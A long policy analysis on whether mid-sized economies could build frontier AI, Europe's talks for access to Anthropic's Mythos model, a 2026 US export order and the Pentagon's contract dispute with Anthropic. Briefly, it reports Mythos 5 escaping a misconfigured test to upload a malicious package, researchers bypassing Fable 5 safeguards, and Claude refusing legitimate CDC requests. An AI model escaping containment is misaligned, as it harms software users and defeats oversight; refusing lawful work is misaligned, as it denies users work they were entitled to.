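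Training a model costs the same no matter how many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the plan, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. If a training run costs $6 billion, ten countries can pay $600 million each and pay separately for their own citizens' use.

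The members would link public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter, with the much larger "gigafactories" that the EU plans to build. They would share the cost of cleaning data and having experts label it, and bring researchers together at a few core sites. Appointed managers would run the project so that governments would not have to agree on every decision. Members would contribute money, computers, data or staff, and in return could receive licences to use the models.

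Abecassis and colleagues believe the partnership could find the staff, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The count is generous, since it would include someone born in France who has spent their whole career in California.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
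| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These projections start from 2025 estimates for Elon Musk's xAI and assume that costs keep growing at their past rates, 2.4-fold a year for training and 1.9-fold for clusters. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimates in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 2028 training run would cost more than $20 billion. Abecassis and colleagues also list higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, who expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026.

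### The Moonshot

Anton Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) days after an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its best models. Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, usually advises middle powers to import frontier AI. The essay sets out what they would have to do if they could no longer rely on imports, and Leicht invites sceptics to read it as proof that middle powers will never do it.

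The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core of a coalition, with a standing invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. The coalition would set up a company organized like today's frontier developers. It would absorb the best teams from firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, but not their brands, which Leicht thinks have lost the respect of top researchers. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company and keep civil servants out of its technical work. Treasuries would provide most of the funding and own the shares.

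The company would then buy about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. It would rent other computers until its own data centres opened.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Political costs | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
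| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Coding agents from other developers | $3 billion |

The political costs cover cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people the project harms. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes" and considers it necessary because AI will probably become less popular during the project.

The staff budget allows $40 billion over four years for about 3,000 technical employees, or roughly $3.3 million each per year. Their cash pay would need to be that high because the company could not offer shares likely to rise sharply in value. Some of the figures are rough. Leicht allots $10 billion to 150 senior researchers, but the essay's suggested pay of $5 million to $8 million a year for each would total less than $5 billion over the four years. Leicht claims only that the total is the right order of magnitude.

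### Why the figures differ

The Blueprint's table gives the price of one training run and one cluster, but the Blueprint notes that a leading developer may undertake several of each in a year. Leicht's total covers a whole company over four years, including $170 billion for staff, acquisitions and political costs, none of which are in the Blueprint's projections.

Estimates of the cost of computing still differ greatly. A partnership that bought a leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would spend about $40 billion, a seventh of what Leicht allows for chips and data centres. (This excludes the cost of training runs, which already includes a share of the hardware.) Leicht assumes the project needs as much computing power as one major American developer has scheduled. Most of it would go to experiments, further training and the company's own coding agents, AI systems that write and run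 software. Abecassis and colleagues hope that clever design can replace some of this spending, as it did for DeepSeek. Leicht replies that a rival with more computers would probably find any new method first.

Recent company spending supports the larger estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Leicht's budget for chips, data centres and rented computers is about $80 billion a year, twice Anthropic's current rate. Anthropic would pass that amount in about six months if its spending kept growing at the same pace. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American companies, led by Amazon and Alphabet, expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026.

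In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that by 2030 the largest training runs could need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. In response, Belfield proposed a joint project led by the United States. This would secure the chips, but it would give the other members no alternative to American AI.

A third proposal would start much smaller. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, want middle powers to merge their existing public laboratories and national companies, as European governments pooled their aircraft industries to compete with Boeing. They would begin with four laboratories rather than twenty. Because the world already has enough good open models, the new company would first build demand for those and sell access to them through a single service, rather than train a $2 billion frontier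 model. This avoids much of the early risk, but it would not worry OpenAI or Anthropic for some years.

### Whether second place helps

Abecassis and colleagues expect their partnership to strengthen its members' negotiating power even if it never takes the lead. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by someone who worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes the argument most directly, saying that a better home-grown model improves a country's next-best alternative and weakens American companies' power over prices. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, written by an investor, makes a similar case for a model good enough to make a cut-off of access "survivable rather than catastrophic".

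Leicht opposes building a fast follower, a developer that stays some months behind the most capable models instead of competing to lead. If Washington keeps the best systems for itself, Leicht argues, a follower's model will not replace them, and the follower will fall further behind because it can no longer study or imitate them. If Washington allows exports, a country would do better to import the best models and spend its money on using them well.

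Under the outside-option principle, a follower improves a government's terms only if it is worth more to the government than continuing to bargain, or more than 50 in the earlier example of a deal worth 100. The Blueprint's claim therefore holds only if the follower can do much of the work the government would otherwise need a frontier developer for.

The threshold also rises as frontier models improve. If better private models increase the value of the deal to 200, the government can expect 100 from bargaining, so a follower worth 60, which would have helped before, no longer does. For the government to keep its leverage, the partnership's model would have to become more useful about as fast as frontier models do.

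Leicht's argument is strongest for military and cyber defence, where a model's value depends on what an opponent has. It is weaker for most middle powers, which have access today but might lose it next year. If talks or contracts can break down suddenly, even a fallback below the threshold improves a country's terms somewhat, and the country can use it after a breakdown. Suppose a country faces a 10 percent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $100 billion, and a follower could prevent 30 percent of that loss. The follower would be worth $3 billion a year as insurance, which is far more than Apertus cost and a small fraction of the $125 billion a year that Leicht's project would need.

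A better alternative might win lower prices or longer notice periods from Anthropic, but it would not necessarily influence the US government. Leicht thinks Washington barely considered its allies before the June order, and the prospect of losing foreign customers can't deter officials who don't consider it.

A public model that matched the frontier would be a much stronger alternative, but the threat to build one is hard to believe. Suppose a frontier developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that governments would fund the project and a 30 percent chance that it would succeed if funded. The overall chance of success is then 3 percent, so if the developer would lose $100 billion to a successful rival, it would concede at most $3 billion to prevent the project. The 10 percent estimate may be too high, since Leicht expects that "in the real world, none of this will happen."

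### What falling prices do for a follower

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75 percent of the questions correctly for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

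These are the costs of running a model. If they keep falling at that rate, a ministry that pays $13 million this year for a given level of performance could pay $1 million for it next year. A country with a fixed number of chips could also serve many more people in an emergency. The estimate does not show that training has become 13 times cheaper, and a follower trying to stay six months behind the frontier has to keep training new models.

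Frontier developers benefit from the same fall in costs. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are therefore less of a threat to these developers than they seem. The fall also makes a cheap public model less useful for bargaining over price. If the public model would save the ministry $5 million on this year's $13 million bill, the same percentage saving on next year's bill would be less than $400,000, so the developer would have much less need to offer a discount.

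### American chips and the coercion shield

Both plans would run on American chips, and Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that they assume continued access to them. A project meant to reduce dependence on the United States would therefore need the US government's permission to start. According to Brookings, the US government could respond to even a modest joint effort by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening the rules for cloud contracts or using its security alliances to discourage members. Japan's Noetra project, which has investment from 44 companies and organizations, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and would be exposed to the same pressure.

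Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the project, because it wants many customers rather than a few very large ones. If that failed and Washington blocked chip sales to the project, the coalition would use what Leicht calls a coercion shield, in which members restrict supplies that chip factories need. These include the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the most advanced chips, as well as European and Asian materials and memory. The restrictions would hurt Nvidia too, giving it another reason to press the government to relent. The coalition would ask only that sales continue, and Leicht thinks Washington might prefer to tolerate a project it expected to fail.

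*Against Comparative Advantage* objects that such a threat works only if those making it can endure retaliation in technology and in areas such as trade and defence, which few middle powers could. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a workshop that Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance held with the Carnegie Endowment, adds that a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. Brookings opposes using supply chains as a weapon at all, arguing that this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

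An American ban on chip sales would stop the project's expansion at once, while a ban on new lithography machines would mainly delay future factories, unless ASML also stopped servicing the existing ones. Withholding memory chips would hurt sooner, but the main suppliers outside the United States are in South Korea, which Leicht doubts would reliably join. Leicht admits that the shield would also use up some of the coalition's best bargaining assets, which it could otherwise offer in return for access to American models.

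### Buying off the members

The United States could weaken the coalition by offering individual members something better. The Stanford memo notes that Washington has an incentive to use bilateral deals to stop middle powers from forming a separate AI ecosystem. Leicht thinks Britain would be especially hard to keep in the coalition, because the United States might offer it data centres and an exemption from export controls.

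Britain has already had an offer of this kind. When it agreed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment, mostly in AI infrastructure. But the deal shows why a government might hesitate to leave a coalition for American promises. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that efforts to settle a dispute over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules have stalled, and that the United States has threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes.

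American officials openly dislike separate national systems. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Helberg (2026), a US under secretary of state, called the idea that every country should build its own AI "backward and counterproductive". In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, the draft said that signatories could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organization, but the wording could also cover a middle-power project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

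Leicht's remedy is to make members commit most of their money, staff and computers early and irrevocably. Suppose a country has promised $50 billion to a project it expects to bring $60 billion in benefits. Its net gain would be $10 billion, so an American offer worth $20 billion would tempt it to leave. If it has already paid $30 billion that it cannot recover, staying costs only another $20 billion. It then gains $40 billion by staying and will refuse the offer. The same commitment makes a cautious government less willing to join, particularly if it doubts the project will work.

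Brookings suggests a milder version, in which members lose access to shared computers, models and public contracts if they stop contributing.

### Time, staff and the rivals' own agents

Leicht expects the new company to produce a model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first clusters open, and perhaps to reach the frontier within two years of its launch. On that schedule, a project launched in January 2027 would reach the frontier by early 2029. Until then, its members would have a plan but no working alternative, and several of their governments would face elections.

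Europe's record suggests that two years is optimistic. The Blueprint counted on five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 chips. The European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, and Brookings reports that the first gigafactories are likely to start operating around mid-2028. Governments can build faster in a crisis. Leicht points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 gas shortage. But voters could see that they needed gas that winter, and the need for another AI model may be less obvious to them.

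A public developer's high pay would also have to attract people with inside knowledge as well as skill, because much of what frontier developers know is secret. Researchers take that knowledge with them when they change jobs, so Leicht describes hiring them as "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". This may stop working as developers divide their staff into separate teams that know less about each other's work.

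The project would also need AI agents from the companies it is meant to replace. Leicht expects agents to do most of the work at a frontier developer in 2027, and a new company would not have good enough agents of its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building frontier language models, but Leicht hopes OpenAI might sell access at a high price, at least for the first year or so.

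The project would depend on OpenAI to sell it agents and on Washington to allow chip exports, which conflicts with using it as a threat. Both would be more willing to cooperate if they expected the project to fail, but developers will make concessions only if they think it may succeed. A coalition that advertised the project as leverage would give its suppliers a reason to cut it off before it had a model.

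### Negotiating access instead

Leicht's usual advice, given in the earlier essay *Import Imperatives*, is that governments should sign long-term framework agreements with frontier developers. These would set terms for the government's own use and guarantee conditions for private companies. The essay separates three risks because each needs a different remedy. A country can protect itself against rising prices by keeping the ability to switch developers. It can prepare for suppliers rationing computing power during a shortage by using data centres in several places, including some at home. It cannot fully avoid a deliberate cut-off, but it can keep secure systems for national security and share a fallback such as Mistral with its allies.

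That last suggestion seems to conflict with *The Moonshot*, where Leicht calls second place "no consolation" once the frontier is closed. The two essays are easier to reconcile if the fallback only has to keep hospitals and tax offices running, since a model well behind the frontier can do that. A defence ministry, however, might need a model as good as its opponents'.

Brookings also rejects a race to the frontier, but doesn't think access agreements are enough. It wants middle powers to pool computing and some research, make their systems portable between suppliers, and concentrate on AI for factories, power grids and hospitals, where American companies are less established and security rules may exclude Chinese ones. Leverage would come mainly from public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. Committing 0.5 percent of that to AI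 bought on common terms would create €10 billion of demand each year, as much as the total public contribution planned for the gigafactories.

Brookings estimates that even this more modest strategy would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, and concedes that existing European and national programmes can plausibly provide only tens of billions. But purchasing has an advantage over a planned public model as a bargaining tool, because governments already have budgets for it and can move a contract as soon as another acceptable supplier exists.

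Buyers can use competition among American developers to negotiate price, testing or notice periods, but an American export order could cover all of those developers at once. The Stanford memo raises the possibility that the US government could guarantee access in return for safety and security commitments. It also warns that many countries do not trust such assurances, and that those without something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, may have little to bargain with. OpenAI and Anthropic, like Microsoft, cannot promise a foreign government that they will disobey American law, but a contract with a developer could still provide for compensation if access is cut off.

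## Europe's negotiation for access to Claude Mythos, and the June 2026 shutdown

In the spring of 2026, the European Union negotiated with Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a model that no European company could match. Anthropic made an offer after about eight weeks. Less than two weeks later, the US government barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The EU did not confirm until September that its cybersecurity agency was testing one of them.

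The model at the centre of the talks, Claude Mythos Preview, is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, which makes it useful both to attackers and to the people who repair the flaws. In early April Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations, mostly American companies such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Within two months they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A French bank that ran the same software as JPMorgan could not use Mythos to check it.

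### The talks with the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, held four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The Commission received a good deal of information about Mythos's risks but no access to the model. Finance ministers wanted European banks to have it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to get access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice.

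The Commission then hinted that it might compel access to Mythos. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that once the EU's AI Act gave it enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports this remark and describes an offer from a competitor. In the second week of May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer a new OpenAI model that could find software flaws.

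Anthropic said it needed clearance from Washington before giving any foreign government access, according to Quartz (2026). Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* reports that White House officials had recently rejected, on security grounds, the company's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organizations. At the time, the Commission had no date for a meeting with the Trump administration.

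Commission officials flew to San Francisco for talks on May 28. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1. An ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed."

*Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reports that it was still an open question how much of the EU's own systems Anthropic would be able to see while ENISA used the model. The model has to read a network's code to look for flaws, and it produces a list of unrepaired weaknesses, so the EU had reason to worry about who else might see that list. Anthropic worried that someone could steal or misuse the access, and it required every new partner to meet security conditions first. Digital Watch's *Anthropic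 offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU therefore had to set up a secure way of using the model. The EU had not done so when the US government intervened.

### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and passed requests about hacking to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for Glasswing partners.

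Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available. Until then, American export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*).

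The letter cited national security without giving details. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and it feared that hostile users could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that no developer could make a model completely resistant to such workarounds, and that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. More than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

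| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Open to the public | Selected Glasswing partners | Has an offer, terms not agreed |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | No access |
| June 26 | Off for everyone | US government approves some American organizations | No access |
| July 1 | Open to the public again | Some American organizations | No access |
| September 10 | Open to the public | ENISA confirmed as a user | Testing Mythos 5 |

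The order made no exception for allies. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The model had been public for three days, so few hospitals can have depended on it, but a future order might cover a model they had used for a year.

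Some early users kept access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) identifies two of them, the American companies Dragos and Cisco. The article also reports that the order cut ENISA off, but ENISA had not yet gained access. On July 1 the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). If ENISA had agreed terms for the Preview in early June, it might have kept using it through the shutdown.

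### OpenAI's restricted release and the end of the curbs

Two weeks after the order, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied and offered a preview only to government-approved partners. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) dates the limited release to June 26. A European ministry that had turned to OpenAI after the Anthropic shutdown would also have had to wait for GPT-5.6.

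On the same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the export controls on both models on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's approach volatile.

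To redeploy Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, technical staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. These promises are voluntary, and some continue work that was already under way.

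The United States obtained all this in eighteen days without threatening to build its own model. It could stop Anthropic from selling its best product, and the company had just filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion. No public alternative proposed in Europe would have cost Anthropic nearly as much, or as soon.

### ENISA's access in September

The Commission confirmed on September 10 that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. This was 101 days after the first reports of the offer, and the export controls had been in force for only eighteen of those days. But when the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners, so the government may have delayed ENISA's access for longer. The scope of that access had also been in dispute for months, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after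 a 3-month delay*. Nobody has publicly explained how much of the delay each factor caused.

ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence. It did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version, and neither did Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A partner with access to one version evidently cannot count on getting the next. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's version, and those safeguards could affect what its tests find.

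The day before the announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The incident makes the long argument about secure handling look more reasonable, whatever its drawbacks.

OpenAI gave ENISA access faster than Anthropic did. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on September 3, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which has never released Mythos generally, but ENISA also received GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, before it got Mythos 5, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

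### Announcements and money

European politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for AI that nobody abroad could turn off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country's security now depended on its AI capability.

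On June 3, nine days before the shutdown order, the Commission published a package on technological sovereignty that aimed for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. This was the largest sum in the discussion, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

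In July the Commission then published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which warns of dependence on foreign systems "that others can suddenly switch off". The plan estimates that a European frontier capability would cost hundreds of billions of euros. The main sum it lists for AI in cybersecurity is €200 million, which would be a thousandth of a €200 billion effort and comes from existing research and technology programmes. The plan also describes a new fund that would buy shares in technology companies, but the Commission, which had begun consulting governments about it on June 3, was still doing so in July.

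Other funding efforts were under way before the order. By mid-June, Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion, which mostly reflected investors' interest rather than a government's decision. The EU had been planning its AI gigafactories since the previous year. The shutdown may have made these projects easier to defend, but it is hard to find a large public commitment that it caused.

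Governments did act where a European substitute already existed. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, and Germany's equivalent agency also changed supplier. Data analysis software is much easier to replace than Mythos, however. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes these decisions as part of Europe's gradual move to put its national security data on its own systems while keeping American technology for commercial use.

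The action plan's most direct response is a set of access guidelines, due by the end of 2026. They will suggest how developers should choose which European organizations get a powerful model, and what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws one. The guidelines will not bind developers. The Commission is also considering joint purchasing, which would let several governments negotiate for a model together.

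### What moved Anthropic

The Commission has not said whether Anthropic made the offer because of pressure or would have made it anyway. The company faced several pressures at once in May, and they varied widely in how much they could have cost it.

The threat of a European equivalent was the weakest source of leverage. The French bank BNP Paribas and Mistral had started work on one during the standoff, but they had nothing comparable to show in May. They also meant to continue whether or not ENISA got Mythos, so granting access would not have stopped the project. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, so one more competitor in France would have changed its outlook very little.

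OpenAI's offer put more pressure on Anthropic because the model it offered already existed. If Anthropic had kept refusing, OpenAI could have become the EU's main partner in cyber defence, with an advantage in later sales to governments and banks. Anthropic made its own offer about three weeks later, which is consistent with that pressure having had an effect. But the Commission kept asking for Mythos after OpenAI had written, which suggests it did not regard the OpenAI model as a full substitute.

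From August, the AI Act allowed the Commission to demand access to a model to evaluate its risks, and to fine a developer that broke the rules up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The threat of these powers may have encouraged Anthropic to settle early. That explanation does not fit the outcome very closely, however, because ENISA wanted to use the model to protect European networks, and ENISA does not enforce the Act. Access came five weeks after the powers took effect, and the Commission credited "constructive collaboration" rather than the law.

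Anthropic also had little to lose by giving ENISA access. In the last week of May it said it expected to offer models of this class to all its customers within weeks, so ENISA would be getting them only slightly early. Glasswing partners pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If ENISA submitted 10 billion tokens of code and got back 1 billion, the bill would be $375,000. Good relations with European regulators and customers were worth far more than that to a company about to sell shares.

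Anthropic's security concerns gave it reasons both to withhold Mythos from Europe and to share it. It had restricted access because attackers might misuse the model, but it also believed that similar models would soon be common, which was a reason to give European defenders a head start. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in April that he wanted allied governments to have the technology.

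The offer to ENISA was also part of a wider expansion of access. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, after weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Because Anthropic was inviting many others at the same time, the offer is weaker evidence of European pressure than an exception for the EU alone would have been.

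Washington's position had probably changed too. The White House had blocked a smaller expansion in the spring, but by June Anthropic was able to announce a bigger one. Such a change would explain the timing better than anything the Commission did in May. Pressure from Brussels may still have decided whether the new partners included an EU agency. The evidence supports little more than that, and none of it suggests that a public model was the reason.

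### Britain and Canada

Britain got access to Mythos first, by testing it for Anthropic. Its AI Security Institute evaluated the model before Anthropic released it to partners, and as of June 1 the institute was the only foreign government body publicly known to have had access. It later helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic learned from these tests where its defences were weak, so it had its own reason to give the institute access.

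The EU had less to offer. It admits in its action plan that most of the leading organizations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it proposes a European one for 2027. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for advanced models, began that work with a team of 36. A good testing institute costs a tiny fraction of what a frontier model does, and it may well be the better investment for a government that mainly wants early access.

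Canada, like Britain, had no comparable model with which to threaten Anthropic. It already had access to Mythos when it announced its public supercomputer.

Neither country's good relations protected it from the order of June 12, which applied to British and Canadian users of the new models as much as to anyone else. The order could also have stopped Anthropic's own staff in both countries from using the models. A testing institute helps a government get access from a developer, but the US Commerce Department can still block that access.

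### What a developer can promise

Even if a developer promises a foreign government access, the developer's own government can block it. Suppose a ministry estimates a 20 percent chance each year that the developer will withdraw a model for its own reasons, and an independent 10 percent chance that Washington will order it to. The ministry then has a 28 percent chance of losing the model each year. A firm contract might reduce the first risk to 2 percent and the total to about 12 percent, but no contract with the developer can bring the total below 10 percent.

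A second American supplier reduces the remaining risk less than an independent one would, because the same government can restrict both. If Anthropic and OpenAI each faced an independent 10 percent chance of an order, the ministry would have a 1 percent chance of losing both. If the US government always acted against both at once, that chance would stay at 10 percent. In June it restricted the two companies within two weeks of each other. OpenAI's offer therefore gave the Commission some leverage over Anthropic but much less protection against the US government.

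Moving the computers to Europe would not necessarily help either. The order applied to users based on their nationality, so it would also have covered Europeans using Mythos 5 in a European data centre that Anthropic supplied. Microsoft's arrangements for backup code in Switzerland address a similar problem for office software and cloud services, but those customers mainly need an existing system to keep running. A security agency wants the newest model, because attackers may soon have one as good.

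A contract could still help by requiring Anthropic to contest an order, give as much notice as the law allows, and keep the previous model available. The last requirement would have been useful in June, when Anthropic's older models stayed on and a user who lost Fable 5 could switch to Opus 4.8. Compensation would be harder to get, since a developer would probably insist on an exception for government orders.

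Such an order would not reach a fallback that Europeans run themselves, though the fallback would be weaker than Mythos. Chinese models could reportedly do most of what Fable 5 did. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already repairing flaws successfully with less sophisticated models. For much routine defence, then, the EU may have had a better alternative than the argument over Mythos implied.

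For the newest models, the EU would need assurances from both Washington and Anthropic. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group that would settle disputes over AI export controls before they interrupt access. The group could not overrule the Commerce Department, but it might give European governments some warning and a chance to object, whereas the June 12 order took effect as soon as it arrived.

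## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026, less than four months before its export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government was trying, as a customer, to change Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the company to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon moved its work to competitors. The Pentagon, which wanted fewer safeguards, had far more leverage over Anthropic than the European Commission did when it asked for access to Mythos.

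### The demand and the deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding to.

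In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a similar clause be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand also applied to Anthropic's competitors.

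Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

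Amodei refused in public on February 26. President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline.

### What each side argued

Amodei's main point about surveillance was that a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) argues that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

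Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought current models made too many mistakes to run them, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesperson, denied that the Pentagon wanted to do either of these things. The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as asking only for permission to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), officials thought the two limits had too many grey areas and did not want to argue individual cases with a company. For example, if an analyst searched a database covering a million Americans for a foreign spy's contacts, the Pentagon might consider it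 counterintelligence while Anthropic considered it mass surveillance.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence for the Pentagon's position, because officers can't sensibly wait for a company's approval during an operation.

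Michael also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some legitimate requests in 2025. The refusals show that safeguards can interfere with lawful government work, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

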